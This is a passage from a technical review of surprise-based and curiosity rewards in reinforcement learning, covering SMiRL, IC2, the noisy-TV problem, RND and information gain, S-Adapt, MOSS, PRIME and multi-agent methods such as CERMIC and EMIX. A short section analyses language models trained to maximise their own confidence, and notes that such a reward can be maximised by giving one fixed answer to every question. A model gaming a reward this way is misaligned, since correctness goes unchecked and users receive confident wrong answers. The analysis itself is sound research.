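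A reward for novelty need not cancel a reward for familiarity, because the two cover different periods. SMiRL compares a state with the current episode, whereas Berseth and colleagues point out that conventional novelty methods compare it with all the agent's past experience. Suppose the novelty bonus for a location is 1/√N, where N counts every visit since training began. The bonus for the safe room is 1 on the first visit and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. It helps the agent discover the room and then nearly disappears, while the SMiRL reward for staying there returns in every episode.

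These experiments are good evidence that insufficient exploration can be the problem, but they do not show that a novelty bonus works in general. HauntedHouse was designed with a calm place behind the doors, which an exploring agent could find. In the still grid, a bonus would make the agent wander during training, but standing still would again earn the most once the bonus had faded. In a further test with fixed-length episodes, the learning algorithm also had trouble with optimisation on Treadmill, although agents in Cliff and Pedestal still learned to fall less often.

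### Looking away

An agent with a limited view can also avoid disorder by keeping it out of sight, as the SMiRL agent often did in the two-room experiment by Rhinehart and colleagues. This can also be optimal, because the agent's camera view of an empty room is as steady as its view of a room full of stopped particles.

Rhinehart and colleagues connect this behaviour to an assumption in the free-energy literature, where Friston and co-authors argue that if an organism's sensations have low entropy, the hidden states of its environment do too. The proof requires a smooth one-to-one correspondence between states and observations. This condition fails when an agent cannot see the whole environment, because many arrangements of the unseen part produce the same observation.

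Their method, Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2), applies the reward to the agent's beliefs. A neural network turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution q_t over the hidden state z, which covers objects out of view. The program also keeps q̄, the average of all the beliefs held so far in the episode. Rhinehart and colleagues compare several rewards built from these distributions:

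- *Certainty* pays E[log₂ q_t(z)], which is high when the agent knows the present state.
- *Niche creation* pays E[log₂ q̄(z)], which is high when the agent knows the state and the state stays the same.
- *State information gain* pays for how much each observation improves on the model's prediction.
- *IC2* pays −D(q_t‖q̄), which is high when the present belief resembles the average belief.

In a simple example, a particle jumps to one of eight cells at random at each step, and an agent can ignore it, watch it or stop it. If the agent's belief is accurate, its long-run rewards per step are as follows.

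| Reward | Ignoring the particle (bits) | Watching it (bits) | Stopping it (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMiRL on raw observations | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Certainty | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| State information gain | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Only niche creation makes stopping the particle the single best choice. IC2 gives the same reward to an agent that stays permanently ignorant as to one that stops the particle, because a belief that never changes never differs from its own average. The IC2 formula therefore does not rule out hiding.

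In the experiments, however, IC2 agents sought out the particles and stopped them. One possible reason is that even an occasional glimpse of a particle changes the agent's belief. Rhinehart and colleagues also credit the part of the formula that rewards uncertain beliefs, which they expect to encourage exploration. They tested each reward in three environments, with three training runs each and 150 evaluation episodes per method. IC2 and the sum of niche creation and information gain gave the best control overall. As predicted in the table, agents rewarded only for information gain watched moving objects without interfering.

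The other rewards had side effects. In a Doom arena with monsters on all sides, the niche-creation agent shot the monsters it could see at the start, then turned left and right over the cleared area so that few others came into view. In a room with a bouncing box, the agent with the combined reward tended to trap the box against a wall instead of freezing it. The researchers suspect it did this because a trapped box still moved a little and so kept supplying information.

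Any reward based on beliefs depends on the model that produces them. If the model does not represent particles in the next room, the agent has no uncertainty about them to reduce and loses no reward by hiding. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore train a separate exploration policy to visit places where the model predicts badly, and use its data to improve the model. As in HauntedHouse, training needed a reward for seeking surprise as well as one for avoiding it.

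### Language models rewarded for certainty

Some large language models have been trained with a related reward. Such a model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training can reward low entropy in these probabilities, or high confidence in the finished answer, without checking whether the answer is correct. The reward measures surprise at the model's own output rather than at the world, so the model can always lower its surprise by becoming more certain of what it writes.

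*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Wang and colleagues with first observing that optimising entropy alone can significantly improve reasoning, and Agarwal and colleagues with first studying the method in the later stages of language-model training. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains across several model families and sizes on tests that include the mathematics problem sets GSM8K and MATH500. The largest gains were in Qwen2.5-Math models, which started at or near zero because they often failed to follow the instructions, so much of their improvement may reflect answers in the required form rather than better mathematics. Models that already followed instructions also improved, which is stronger evidence for the method.

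Training a model to be more certain, without marking its answers, can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on how often it already favours the right answer. In an invented example, a model chooses between two answers to each of 100 questions. On 70 questions it gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the right answer 40% of the time, so its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give the answer it already favours, accuracy rises to 70%. If the model instead favours the right answer on only 30 questions, the same training lowers accuracy from 46% to 30%. Entropy per answer falls from 0.97 bits to 0 in both cases, so the reward is the same whether accuracy rises or falls.

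The method therefore depends on confidence and correctness already being correlated. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* found the highest correlation in the last few tokens of a response, so it matters which tokens the reward covers. Even if it covers only those tokens, a model can maximise the reward by giving the same answer to every question, since its entropy is then also 0 bits. Training that starts from a capable model may improve its answers before it gets near that point, but nothing in the reward prevents training from reaching it.

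## How agents that seek surprise get stuck, and methods that combine both directions

An agent rewarded for surprise has a reason to leave a dark room, because a place where nothing changes soon stops being surprising, but also to stay near anything it can never learn to predict. The usual example is a television showing static, so researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) credits the example to Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose work on curious machines goes back to 1991.

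### Rewards for prediction error

Achiam and Sastry's exploration bonus is the surprise of the next state under a learned model of transitions. If the state is a camera image, this model has to predict every pixel, including those that have nothing to do with the agent. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues designed the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) to leave out such details. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) describes its parts:

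1. An encoder φ turns each state into a list of features.
2. An inverse model receives the features of two successive states and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this guess teaches the encoder to keep whatever helps to identify the agent's actions.
3. A forward model predicts the next state's features from the present features and the action.

The reward is the forward model's error, r = ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖², where φ is the encoder and φ̂ is the forward model's prediction of its output. Clouds passing a window give no clue to what the agent did, so the encoder can leave them out. It can't filter out noise in this way if the agent controls the noise. Suppose one of the agent's actions switches a television to a random channel. The new picture shows that the agent took that action, so it is useful for the encoder to represent the picture, but the forward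 model still cannot predict which picture will come next.

Random Network Distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), avoids predicting the future. A target network f has fixed random weights, and a predictor network f̂ learns to copy its output on the states the agent visits. The reward is the remaining error, ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖², which should be small for familiar states and large for new ones. The paper considers the objection that a powerful enough learning algorithm might copy the target perfectly on every input, so that even new states would give no reward. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists a similar drawback, that the reward disappears as the predictor adapts, and adds that the method depends on a suitable initialisation of the random network.

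RND can handle some kinds of noise. Its target network always gives the same output for the same picture, so a screen that shows eight pictures in random order stops producing intrinsic reward once the predictor has learned the outputs for all eight. Static is harder to handle because its images rarely repeat. Fickinger and colleagues report that RND performed poorly in their stochastic environments.

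### Why noise keeps paying

Suppose an agent has an eight-sided die that is either fair or a trick die with each of the numbers 1 to 4 on two faces, and it thinks the two are equally likely. The first roll has an expected surprise of 2.81 bits. If the agent already knew which die it had, the expected surprise would be 3 bits for the fair die and 2 for the trick die, or 2.5 on average. The remaining 0.31 bits are the information gain, calculated the same way as for the unknown coin earlier.

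Now the agent rolls a 7, which the trick die does not have. This proves that the die is fair, so the agent has nothing left to learn from it. Over the next 1,000 rolls, a surprisal reward totals 3,000 bits, while an information-gain reward is zero.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that expected surprise always splits into information gain and noise that remains however much the agent learns.

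The die can also stop the agent from exploring the rest of a building. Suppose an unfamiliar room offers 6 bits of surprise on the first visit, but the agent has to walk through a familiar corridor to reach it. Each step in the corridor earns nothing, while each roll of the die earns 3 bits. If the corridor takes more than one step, the agent earns more reward by continuing to roll, even before counting the way back.

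Fickinger and colleagues calculate that an agent that maximises the entropy of its observations would spend time in each state in proportion to 2^h, where h is the entropy, in bits, of the observations that the state produces. If nine rooms have a fixed view and a tenth has a screen with eight equally likely pictures, the agent spends 8/17 of its time, or 47%, in front of the screen. With 1,024 pictures, it spends 99% of its time there.

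Burda and colleagues examined the problem experimentally in a 2019 study of curiosity-driven learning. Elmoznino and colleagues cite that study as finding that surprisal does very well in deterministic environments and fails in stochastic ones.

### Rewards for learning something

Information gain solves the problem in principle, but calculating it requires a belief about every way the environment might work. Elmoznino and colleagues approximate it with a sequence model trained in advance on many sample environments. The model uses in-context learning, which means it improves its predictions from the history of the current episode without changing its weights. One of their rewards compares how well the model predicts the rest of the episode when a given observation is included and when it is masked. In the die example, the first 7 improves the predictions of later rolls, at least until another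 high number gives the same information. Once the agent has identified the die, further rolls don't improve the predictions.

They tested this reward, a related one for learning progress, and plain surprisal on three tasks. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, the surprisal agent performed close to the best possible when the feedback was reliable. In a noisy version, where one colour made the game replace a peg at random before scoring the guess, it did worse than random guessing. The same reversal occurred in Alchemy, a game about discovering how potions transform stones. In the third task, the agent had to estimate an unknown function from measurements that were noisier in some places than in others. The surprisal agent's estimates got worse during training, although its reward kept rising. The other two rewards remained effective under noise in all three tasks.

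In these tasks, though, the result of an action never depends on the state before it. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from a finite number of the model's predictions can match information gain in every environment. An agent that moves through a building is therefore not guaranteed the same protection.

Poor exploration could also come from poor training. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) rules out this explanation by calculating which policies earn the most under each reward. The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display. The display shows partly random digits and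 colours, following a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in either case.

Inspection is the better choice for an agent that wants to learn, because the agent could imitate the display by following the known rule but can never be sure from silence alone that the alarm will never ring. Yet a surprisal reward favours the display for every discount factor, and a reward for rarely seen observations favours it in every episode of at least 64 steps. *Empowerment*, which rewards an agent for how much its actions can influence a later observation, also favours the display.

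Inspecting yields more information gain than just watching if there is a deadline or a discount. Without either, every policy yields the same 2 bits in total, because an agent that just watches eventually becomes almost certain. Viteri and colleagues prove that this tie cannot occur when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. A policy that gathers strictly better evidence then always has a higher total information gain.

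An agent's choices also depend on how its reward measures learning. Suppose four unknown bits describe the world, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. One option reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. If the reward is information gain, the agent gets 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, it gets 1.875 for the first option and 1 for each bit revealed by the second, or 3 in total. The agent then prefers the second option, even though it reveals less, because the reward adds up over more steps.

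### Teammates that are still learning

Unlike a fair die, a teammate that is still learning changes its behaviour during training. At the crossing from the first section, suppose an agent has learned that its teammate goes 90% of the time. Its average surprise at the teammate's choice is 0.47 bits. If the teammate then learns to go only 10% of the time, the average surprise jumps to 3.00 bits, falls as the agent catches up, and rises again at the next change. A curious agent may therefore keep watching its teammate and neglect the task. Rewarding information gain instead of surprise does not prevent this, because a changing teammate keeps giving the agent something to learn.

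*Wonder Wins Ways* (Pan, Liu and Wang, 2025) addresses this problem with CERMIC, a module added to ordinary multi-agent learning algorithms. It compresses an agent's current state and action into a code that should predict the next state and retain little else. The module also keeps a graph of the other agents, with an estimate of each one's future state and relative position, and uses this graph to adjust how much the code may retain. A teammate's move that looks random by itself can become partly predictable once the agent has guessed what the teammate is trying to do. Early in training these guesses are poor, so CERMIC gives them less weight when they fit badly with earlier guesses and with the task reward.

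In theory, the intrinsic reward is the square root of how much a transition changes the agent's beliefs about the module's parameters. Pan and colleagues prove that in linear environments this reward stays close to an established exploration bonus that fades as uncertainty falls. The implementation cannot calculate the reward directly, so it measures how far the code's distribution is from a fixed normal distribution. This does not measure a change in belief, so the proof does not guarantee that the implementation ignores noise.

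CERMIC was tested on 15 tasks, in which agents received sparse task rewards as well as the intrinsic reward. (The paper's text gives the number of tasks as 16, but its table lists 15.) The better of two versions of CERMIC came first or joint first in 12 of them. Some margins were tiny, such as 1.57 against 1.56 in one task, and others were large, such as 6.74 against 5.52 in a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

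A test in a task called Balance bears more directly on distraction by teammates. It compares CERMIC with MAPPO-DB, a curiosity method that ignores what other agents intend:

| Number of agents | Contribution per agent, MAPPO-DB | Contribution per agent, CERMIC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 13.7 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| 8 | 12.1 | 17.3 |

MAPPO-DB's contribution rises at first as the number of agents grows and falls clearly only at eight, although Pan and colleagues describe it as falling with the number of agents. Removing part of CERMIC gives stronger evidence that the filter itself is useful. Without the losses that limit what the code retains, the average score in a flocking task fell from 1.06 to 0.72 and its standard deviation rose from 0.12 to 0.48. Early in training, however, agents with CERMIC sometimes learned more slowly because they also had to learn to model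 their teammates.

### Butterflies and a maze

Filtering out noise improves an agent that seeks surprise, but in some environments an agent does better by minimising surprise. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with two small games, Butterflies (the insect-catching game described earlier) and Maze, where only the agent moves and its task is to find a goal.

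If a map has 64 open cells and the density model treats each cell separately, as in Tetris, an object that spends equal time in every cell adds 7.4 bits of surprise per step, and one that never moves adds none. In Maze, the agent can therefore have 0 bits by standing still or 7.4 by wandering everywhere, and only wandering leads it to the goal. In Butterflies, six free insects add 44.6 bits per step and add nothing once the agent has caught them all, so an agent that seeks surprise should leave them alone.

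Accordingly, the trained surprise minimiser stood still in Maze, while the maximiser learned to reach the goal. In Butterflies, the minimiser learned to hunt the insects, and the maximiser learned to avoid them.

### Letting the agent choose a direction

The method that *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* proposes, S-Adapt, chooses a direction at the start of each episode. It treats the choice as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks among options whose payoffs it has to discover. The program first measures the state entropy of a random agent. After each episode, the bandit receives the feedback

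f = |H − H_random| / H_random,

where H is the entropy of the density model at the end of the episode. It then picks the direction with the highest average feedback plus a bonus that is larger for the direction it has tried less often. The reasoning is that a random agent cannot control its environment, so an agent that ends up far from the random level must be exerting control.

Suppose a random agent in Maze has an entropy of 3 bits. Standing still gives f = 1 and wandering everywhere gives f = 4.4/3 = 1.47, so the bandit settles on seeking surprise. Because entropy cannot fall below zero with discrete states, minimising surprise can never score above 1, even with perfect control, while maximising it has no such limit.

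Over five training runs per game, S-Adapt chose to seek surprise in Maze and consistently found the goal. It chose to avoid surprise in Tetris and in the large version of Butterflies, where it caught more than half the insects. In the small version, both directions changed the entropy by about the same amount, and S-Adapt settled on seeking surprise. In further tests on the large map, S-Adapt caught nearly all the insects when there were few, and kept switching between the two directions at intermediate densities. When there were very many, a random agent already caught most of them, so S-Adapt could change the entropy more by avoiding them, and its task score was low.

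The bandit therefore finds the direction in which the agent can change entropy most, which may not be the direction the designer wants. This weakens the paper's conclusion that S-Adapt earns high task rewards in all its illustrative games.

### Keeping both directions

A designer who does not know which direction will be useful could instead train the agent in both, but adding the two rewards leaves only one direction, at reduced strength. If seeking surprise has weight w and avoiding it has weight 1 − w, the sum is (2w − 1) times the surprise. The novelty bonus for SMiRL did not cancel in this way because it compared states with a longer period of experience.

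Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two directions by giving one neural network two sets of skills, where a *skill* is a version of the policy selected by an extra input vector. With their method, MOSS, the agent practises surprise-seeking skills in the first half of every episode and surprise-avoiding skills in the second. MOSS measures surprise by how far a transition lies from its nearest neighbours in a learned feature space. When a task reward later becomes available, the agent can use skills from either set. They give the example of a household robot that mostly does routine chores but may one day have to put out a fire.

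They report state-of-the-art results on URLB, a benchmark in which agents practise without rewards and then adapt to a task, and better results in the shooting game Doom than either direction achieves alone. The URLB results measure how useful the skills are as preparation, so they do not show that an agent trained on the mixture would catch butterflies or solve a maze without a task reward. The fixed schedule also spends half of each episode on a direction that may be useless in that environment.

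Fickinger and colleagues make the two directions compete in Adversarial Surprise, a method in which an Explore policy and a Control policy take turns moving the same body. Control receives SMiRL's reward, applied to observations instead of states, which rewards it for returning to familiar observations. Explore receives the negative of Control's total reward at the last step of its own turn, so it earns more by leaving the body where Control cannot keep surprise low.

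Under this arrangement, a noisy television rewards Explore only if Control can't get away from it in time. Suppose the screen produces 3 bits of surprise per step, each turn lasts ten steps, and only the second half of Control's turn is scored, as in one version of the method. If Control can walk away within five steps, Explore gains nothing by leaving the body in front of the screen. If the room has no exit, Explore gains 15 bits per turn, and noise is as attractive as before. The proof that Adversarial Surprise explores every underlying state therefore assumes that Control can reach enough calm states.

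In one test, Control learned to pick up a key and lock the door to a room full of randomly moving objects, which stopped Explore from taking the body there. Fickinger and colleagues also report wider exploration than RND and SMiRL, and higher scores in Atari games and Doom without training on the game's own reward. Training two policies against each other can be unstable, as both Zhao and colleagues and the S-Adapt team point out, because each policy's problem changes whenever the other improves.

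### One reward for both directions

Furutanpey and Dustdar object more generally to methods that switch direction. A state that carries 3 bits of surprise earns +3 in one episode and −3 in another, so the reward changes although the environment has not. This would be a serious problem for a policy that did not know the current direction. But S-Adapt includes the direction in the agent's state, and MOSS supplies the skill vector, so what the policy observes determines the sign of the reward. The objection is stronger against Adversarial Surprise, where the change comes from an opponent that is still learning.

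Their alternative, PRIME, uses one reward throughout:

U(s, a) = information gain − λ × expected transition entropy.

While the agent has much to learn, the information term can lead it to explore. Once it has learned everything, only the penalty remains, and the agent prefers actions with predictable results. With λ = 0.5, each roll of a die that the agent knows to be fair earns −1.5 bits, so it prefers to stand still. λ also determines how much noise the agent will tolerate to learn. The first roll of the unknown die offers 0.31 bits of information and 2.5 bits of noise, for a reward of −0.94. The agent would roll it for its immediate reward only if λ were below about 0.12. The working version reduces this problem by withholding some or all of the penalty when the next four steps are likely to be informative.

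PRIME was meant to estimate information gain from disagreement among five neural networks, but the disagreement almost vanished during training. The information term therefore came from a visit count. It pays 0.23 the first time the agent tries an action in a given situation and 0.004 after 99 earlier tries. Furutanpey and Dustdar ran their own small versions of the two games, with 15 training runs per method:

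| Method | Butterflies caught per episode, out of 6 | Best share of Maze episodes reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement among models of the next state | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Training on the task reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

The Maze figures use the best 20 consecutive episodes of each run. SMiRL failed in Maze and the disagreement method failed in Butterflies, as we would expect from the argument against a fixed direction. But RND, which also has a fixed direction, did well in both games. PRIME caught slightly more butterflies than RND but reached the goal less often, so these results do not show that an agent needs to combine directions.

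PRIME's success in Butterflies also has little to do with avoiding surprise. It counts visits by the agent's position, its action and the number of butterflies still alive. The agent seldom sees maps with few butterflies left, so these maps count as new, and the agent reaches them by catching butterflies. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe the agent in this game as a novelty seeker. Leaving the number of butterflies out of the count would have removed this incentive.

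The reward also stops favouring useful behaviour once the agent has explored the maze. By the end of training, PRIME reached the goal in only 4% of episodes, and the other intrinsic rewards led to a similar collapse. Furutanpey and Dustdar expect this because the goal is no longer new to the agent, and they suggest saving the policy from its best period. A designer needs a measure of task success or another stopping rule to identify that period.

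Neither game tests whether PRIME can ignore a noisy television. A caught butterfly does not return, so the noise can run out within a 100-step episode. Furutanpey and Dustdar leave a test with persistent noise and a direct comparison with S-Adapt and MOSS to later work. A maze with a randomly changing screen near the entrance would be a harder test, because an agent would have to leave a permanent source of surprise to find the goal.

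## Surprise at the world and surprise at another agent's policy

When a second agent enters an environment, the first agent has two more things to predict: the states the newcomer brings about and the choices it makes. The first agent can predict one well and the other badly, so a reward for avoiding surprise has to specify which it scores. Most methods researchers have tried on teams score only the states.

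### Three surprises between two agents

Suppose agents 1 and 2 share a room in state s. They choose actions a₁ and a₂ at the same moment, and the next state s′ depends on both. At least three surprises follow:

- Agent 1's *state surprise* is −log₂ p₁(s′), where p₁ is its model of states.
- Agent 1's *policy surprise* is −log₂ π̂₂(a₂ | s), where π̂₂ is its model of agent 2's policy.
- Agent 2's policy surprise is −log₂ π̂₁(a₁ | s), where π̂₁ is agent 2's model of agent 1's policy.

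A better model can lower average policy surprise only to the entropy of agent 2's policy, as with the coin in the first section. For it to fall further, agent 2 must behave differently or agent 1 must have a different partner.

The table lists five things agent 1 can do and their effect on each average.

| What agent 1 does | Its state surprise | Its policy surprise | Agent 2's policy surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
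| Improves its own models | Falls towards the entropy of the states | Falls towards the entropy of agent 2's policy | No direct effect |
| Leaves for a calmer room | Falls | Unchanged if the program still scores agent 2's actions | Unchanged if the program still scores agent 1's actions |
| Restrains agent 2 | Falls if agent 2 was disturbing the room | Falls only if agent 2's choices become more regular | No direct effect |
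| Chooses a steadier partner | Falls if the old partner was disturbing the room | Falls | Depends on the new partner's model |
| Becomes steadier itself | Falls if its own movements are part of the state | No direct effect | Falls once agent 2 has learned the habit |

Agent 1 has the most direct control over agent 2's policy surprise, because that is surprise at agent 1's own actions. But agent 1 can't calculate it alone, since the probabilities come from agent 2's model. A designer has to give agent 1 access to that model or have agent 1 estimate it. ELIGN, covered in the next section, builds a reward on one agent's expectations about another.

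### When state surprise equals policy surprise

Agent 1 has to predict the next state before it knows what agent 2 will do. If it uses a transition model, it averages over agent 2's possible actions:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π̂₂(a₂ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

where the sum runs over a₂. Suppose the environment is deterministic, so that each P on the right is either 0 or 1. Suppose also that each of agent 2's actions leads to a different next state. Then only one term in the sum is not zero, and it equals π̂₂(a₂ | s) for the action that agent 2 took. The two probabilities are the same, so agent 1's state surprise over one step equals its policy surprise.

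If agent 2 stands in an open field and picks uniformly at random among up, down, left, right and stay, each outcome carries 2.32 bits of surprise, whether we measure surprise at the world or at agent 2's policy.

No cell in the first section's seven-cell grid meets the second condition, even without slips. In a corner, only one move is open. If a blocked move leaves agent 2 where it is, the other three moves have the same effect as staying. When agent 2 picks at random, it still causes 2.32 bits of policy surprise, but it remains in the corner four times out of five, so agent 1's average surprise at agent 2's next position is only 0.72 bits.

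With accurate models, the exact relation between the averages is

H(s′ | s, a₁) = H(a₂ | s) + H(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) − H(a₂ | s, a₁, s′).

This comes from writing the joint uncertainty about s′ and a₂ in two ways. The right side is the average policy surprise, plus the randomness of the environment, minus the uncertainty that remains about agent 2's action once the next state is visible. In the corner, this gives 2.32 + 0 − 1.60 = 0.72 bits. If the slips are restored and agent 2 always tries to leave the corner, policy surprise is 0, but a random action replaces the chosen one one time in ten, so agent 2 fails to move 8% of the time. Agent 1's average state surprise is then 0 + 0.40 − 0 = 0.40 bits.

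This relation applies to surprise under a transition model. SMiRL's density model ignores the order of states, so surprise under it can differ from policy surprise even when both conditions hold.

### How the two come apart

In the following cases, agent 1 stands still and has accurate models. Its observations include agent 2's position when agent 2 is in view.

| Situation | State entropy (bits) | Transition entropy (bits) | Agent 1's average policy surprise (bits) |
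|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 walks a fixed loop of eight cells | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 flips a coin between two buttons that keep the same lamp on | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2 jumps to one of eight cells at random, using a separate action for each | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent 2 goes on doing this after agent 1 has left for a still room | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent 2 goes on trying to do this after agent 1 has locked it in one cell | 0 | 0 | 3 |

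The agent on the loop lowers a SMiRL learner's reward as much as the agent that jumps at random, even though its every move is predictable. The agent with the two buttons does not lower the reward at all. A penalty on policy surprise would be larger for the agent with the buttons than for the one on the loop, so a learner with that penalty would avoid the agent with the buttons even though its random choices have no effect on anything.

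Agent 1 removes 3 bits of state entropy by leaving the room, but this has no effect on agent 2's policy. Whether leaving also lowers agent 1's policy surprise depends on which of agent 2's choices the reward counts. Training software often records every agent's actions, so the reward can include choices that agent 1 did not see. If the reward counts only visible choices, agent 1 can avoid the penalty by looking away, as the SMiRL agent did in the two-room experiment.

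Locking agent 2 in a cell has a similar effect. Agent 2 still picks among eight actions at random, but all of them now fail. Agent 1's surprise at agent 2's policy falls only if the lock also removes actions from agent 2's list, or if agent 2 settles on one action.

### A team with shared values

In a cooperative team, all the agents receive the same task reward, and a learning algorithm has to estimate the long-run value of each combination of their actions. *Value factorisation* avoids listing every combination by building the team's value Q_total out of one value per agent. Value Decomposition Networks (VDN) add these up:

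Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_n.

QMIX, a later method, combines the agents' values into Q_total using a neural network that depends on the state. The network can take many forms, but Q_total must never fall when one agent's value rises. So if each agent picks the action with its own highest value, together they pick the combination with the highest Q_total. The agents can therefore be trained centrally, with access to the full state, and then act separately, each using only its own observations.

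Because of this restriction, neither VDN nor QMIX can exactly represent the team's values at the crossing from the first section. Going is better for the team than waiting if the other agent waits, but worse if the other agent goes, so no single ranking of an agent's two actions is right in both cases.

Suri, Shi and colleagues, in *Surprise Minimizing Multi-Agent Learning with Energy-based Models*, add a surprise term to QMIX and call the result EMIX, for Energy-based MIXer. Their motivating case is a self-driving car that brakes correctly but still hits a person who runs into the road. They define surprise as a measure of uncertainty about such abrupt changes. For each batch of stored experience, EMIX does the following:

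1. It calculates σ, the standard deviation of each agent's observations across the batch.
2. A neural network takes in the state, the agents' action values and σ, and produces a surprise value V_i for each agent i.
3. The program pools these values over the team as log Σ exp(V_i), using natural logarithms.
4. It subtracts the pooled value at the present step from the pooled value at the next step. The difference, E, enters the target for learning, which becomes r + βE + γ max Q_total.

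The weight β is 0.01 in the main experiments. The pooling formula has the form of a free energy in physics, which gives the method its name, and its result stays close to the largest value in the team. For three agents, the pooled value is 1.10 when their individual values are (0, 0, 0), 5.01 when they are (5, 0, 0), and 6.10 when they are (5, 5, 5). One agent with high surprise therefore raises the pooled value almost as much as three do.

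### Whether EMIX measures surprise

Surprise, as this report's first section defines it, requires an event and a model that gave the event a probability. EMIX has no such probability. Suri and colleagues write that the part of the network that handles σ does not explicitly model states and represents only how much they vary. Their published algorithm minimises only the error in predicted team values, so training does not push V_i towards the negative logarithm of any probability.

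Because of this, even the sign of V_i is unclear. The learning target adds βE, so the agents gain when the pooled value rises. If a high V_i means high surprise, the formula rewards agents for moving into surprising states. It penalises surprise only if V_i is the negative of surprise. The paper describes V_i both as a mapping to surprise and as a negative free energy, which imply opposite signs.

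The subtraction in step 4 also makes the reward depend almost entirely on changes in the pooled value rather than on its level. Suppose training has finished and the pooled value is 1, then 5, then 1 again. The team receives +4 on entering the middle state and −4 on leaving it. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, these sum to 4 − 3.96 = 0.04, which β reduces to 0.0004. Passing through a surprising state therefore barely changes the team's return, whichever sign V_i has. Under SMiRL, the agent would receive the full penalty for the middle state.

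Of the quantities defined above, state surprise is the closest to what EMIX measures. The input σ is large for a teammate that walks a loop in full view and zero for one that chooses at random between two equivalent buttons. The network receives information about the agents' actions but does not predict what a teammate will do, so it does not measure policy surprise.

The method's two theorems do not settle the matter. According to one, pooling is a contraction, meaning it always brings two different sets of surprise values closer together. But adding 1 to every agent's value raises the pooled value by exactly 1, so the distance stays the same. *Energy-based Surprise Minimization for Multi-Agent Value Factorization* (Suri, Shi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, obtains the contraction by inserting a factor γ < 1 that the preceding steps of the proof do not justify. According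 to the other theorem, an optimal policy has minimum surprise, but the proof treats this as obvious partway through.

### How well EMIX plays

EMIX can still be a useful learning method. Suri and colleagues tested it on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit and sees only part of the map. They compared it with plain QMIX and with SMiRL-QMIX, which they made by adding a SMiRL reward to QMIX. The figures are the percentage of battles won, averaged over five training runs.

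| Battle | QMIX | SMiRL-QMIX | EMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 | 93.4 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 96.0 | 0.2 | 97.2 |
| 8 marines against 9 | 68.3 | 69.9 | 71.0 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 70.4 | 77.9 | 75.4 |
| A large group of banelings | 93.4 | 93.6 | 95.9 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 34.4 | 33.3 | 37.1 |

EMIX beat QMIX in all six battles, and in all twelve in the 2020 version. Most of the gains were small, with a median of about 1.3 percentage points across the twelve battles and four below half a point. The largest was in the battle between three stalkers and five zealots, where EMIX won 52.9% of the time and QMIX 43.4%. The simpler VDN won 68.5% of the time, and the later paper leaves that battle out.

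EMIX's gain over QMIX also reflects two changes, the surprise term and the use of more than one estimate of future value, which counters a known tendency of such methods to overestimate it. In the 2020 version, Suri and colleagues tested the second change without the surprise term, under the name TwinQMIX, and found that it significantly improved on QMIX in the fight against five zealots. They report a further gain from adding the surprise term. In the later paper, Twin QMIX is the name of a version that keeps the surprise values and drops the pooling, so the two sets of ablations can't be combined into one test.

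SMiRL-QMIX won 97.6% of fights against three zealots, but it almost never beat four and never beat five. Suri and colleagues attribute the failure to large approximation errors from using the standard deviations of states directly. The reward for familiar observations may also have kept the stalkers from learning the manoeuvres that a harder fight requires, but the paper did not test this. In the other ten battles, SMiRL-QMIX stayed within eight points of QMIX and was sometimes ahead.

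In a second set of tasks, a team of predators hunts prey. QMIX and all the surprise-based versions reached a return of 40 in the two easier tasks. In a version with penalties, EMIX averaged 24.2, SMiRL-QMIX 19.3 and QMIX 14.3. In the hardest version, they averaged 12.3, 10.5 and 8.8 respectively, with a spread between runs of about 3 for EMIX and 4 for QMIX.

The trained teams also fought differently against the banelings. QMIX agents moved to the middle of a bridge and attacked early, whereas EMIX agents first took positions at the corners, which gave them cover. Suri and colleagues interpret this as awareness of a fast attack. They may be right, but EMIX agents also train on the task reward, and taking cover is a good tactic even without a surprise term.

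### A reward for influencing another agent

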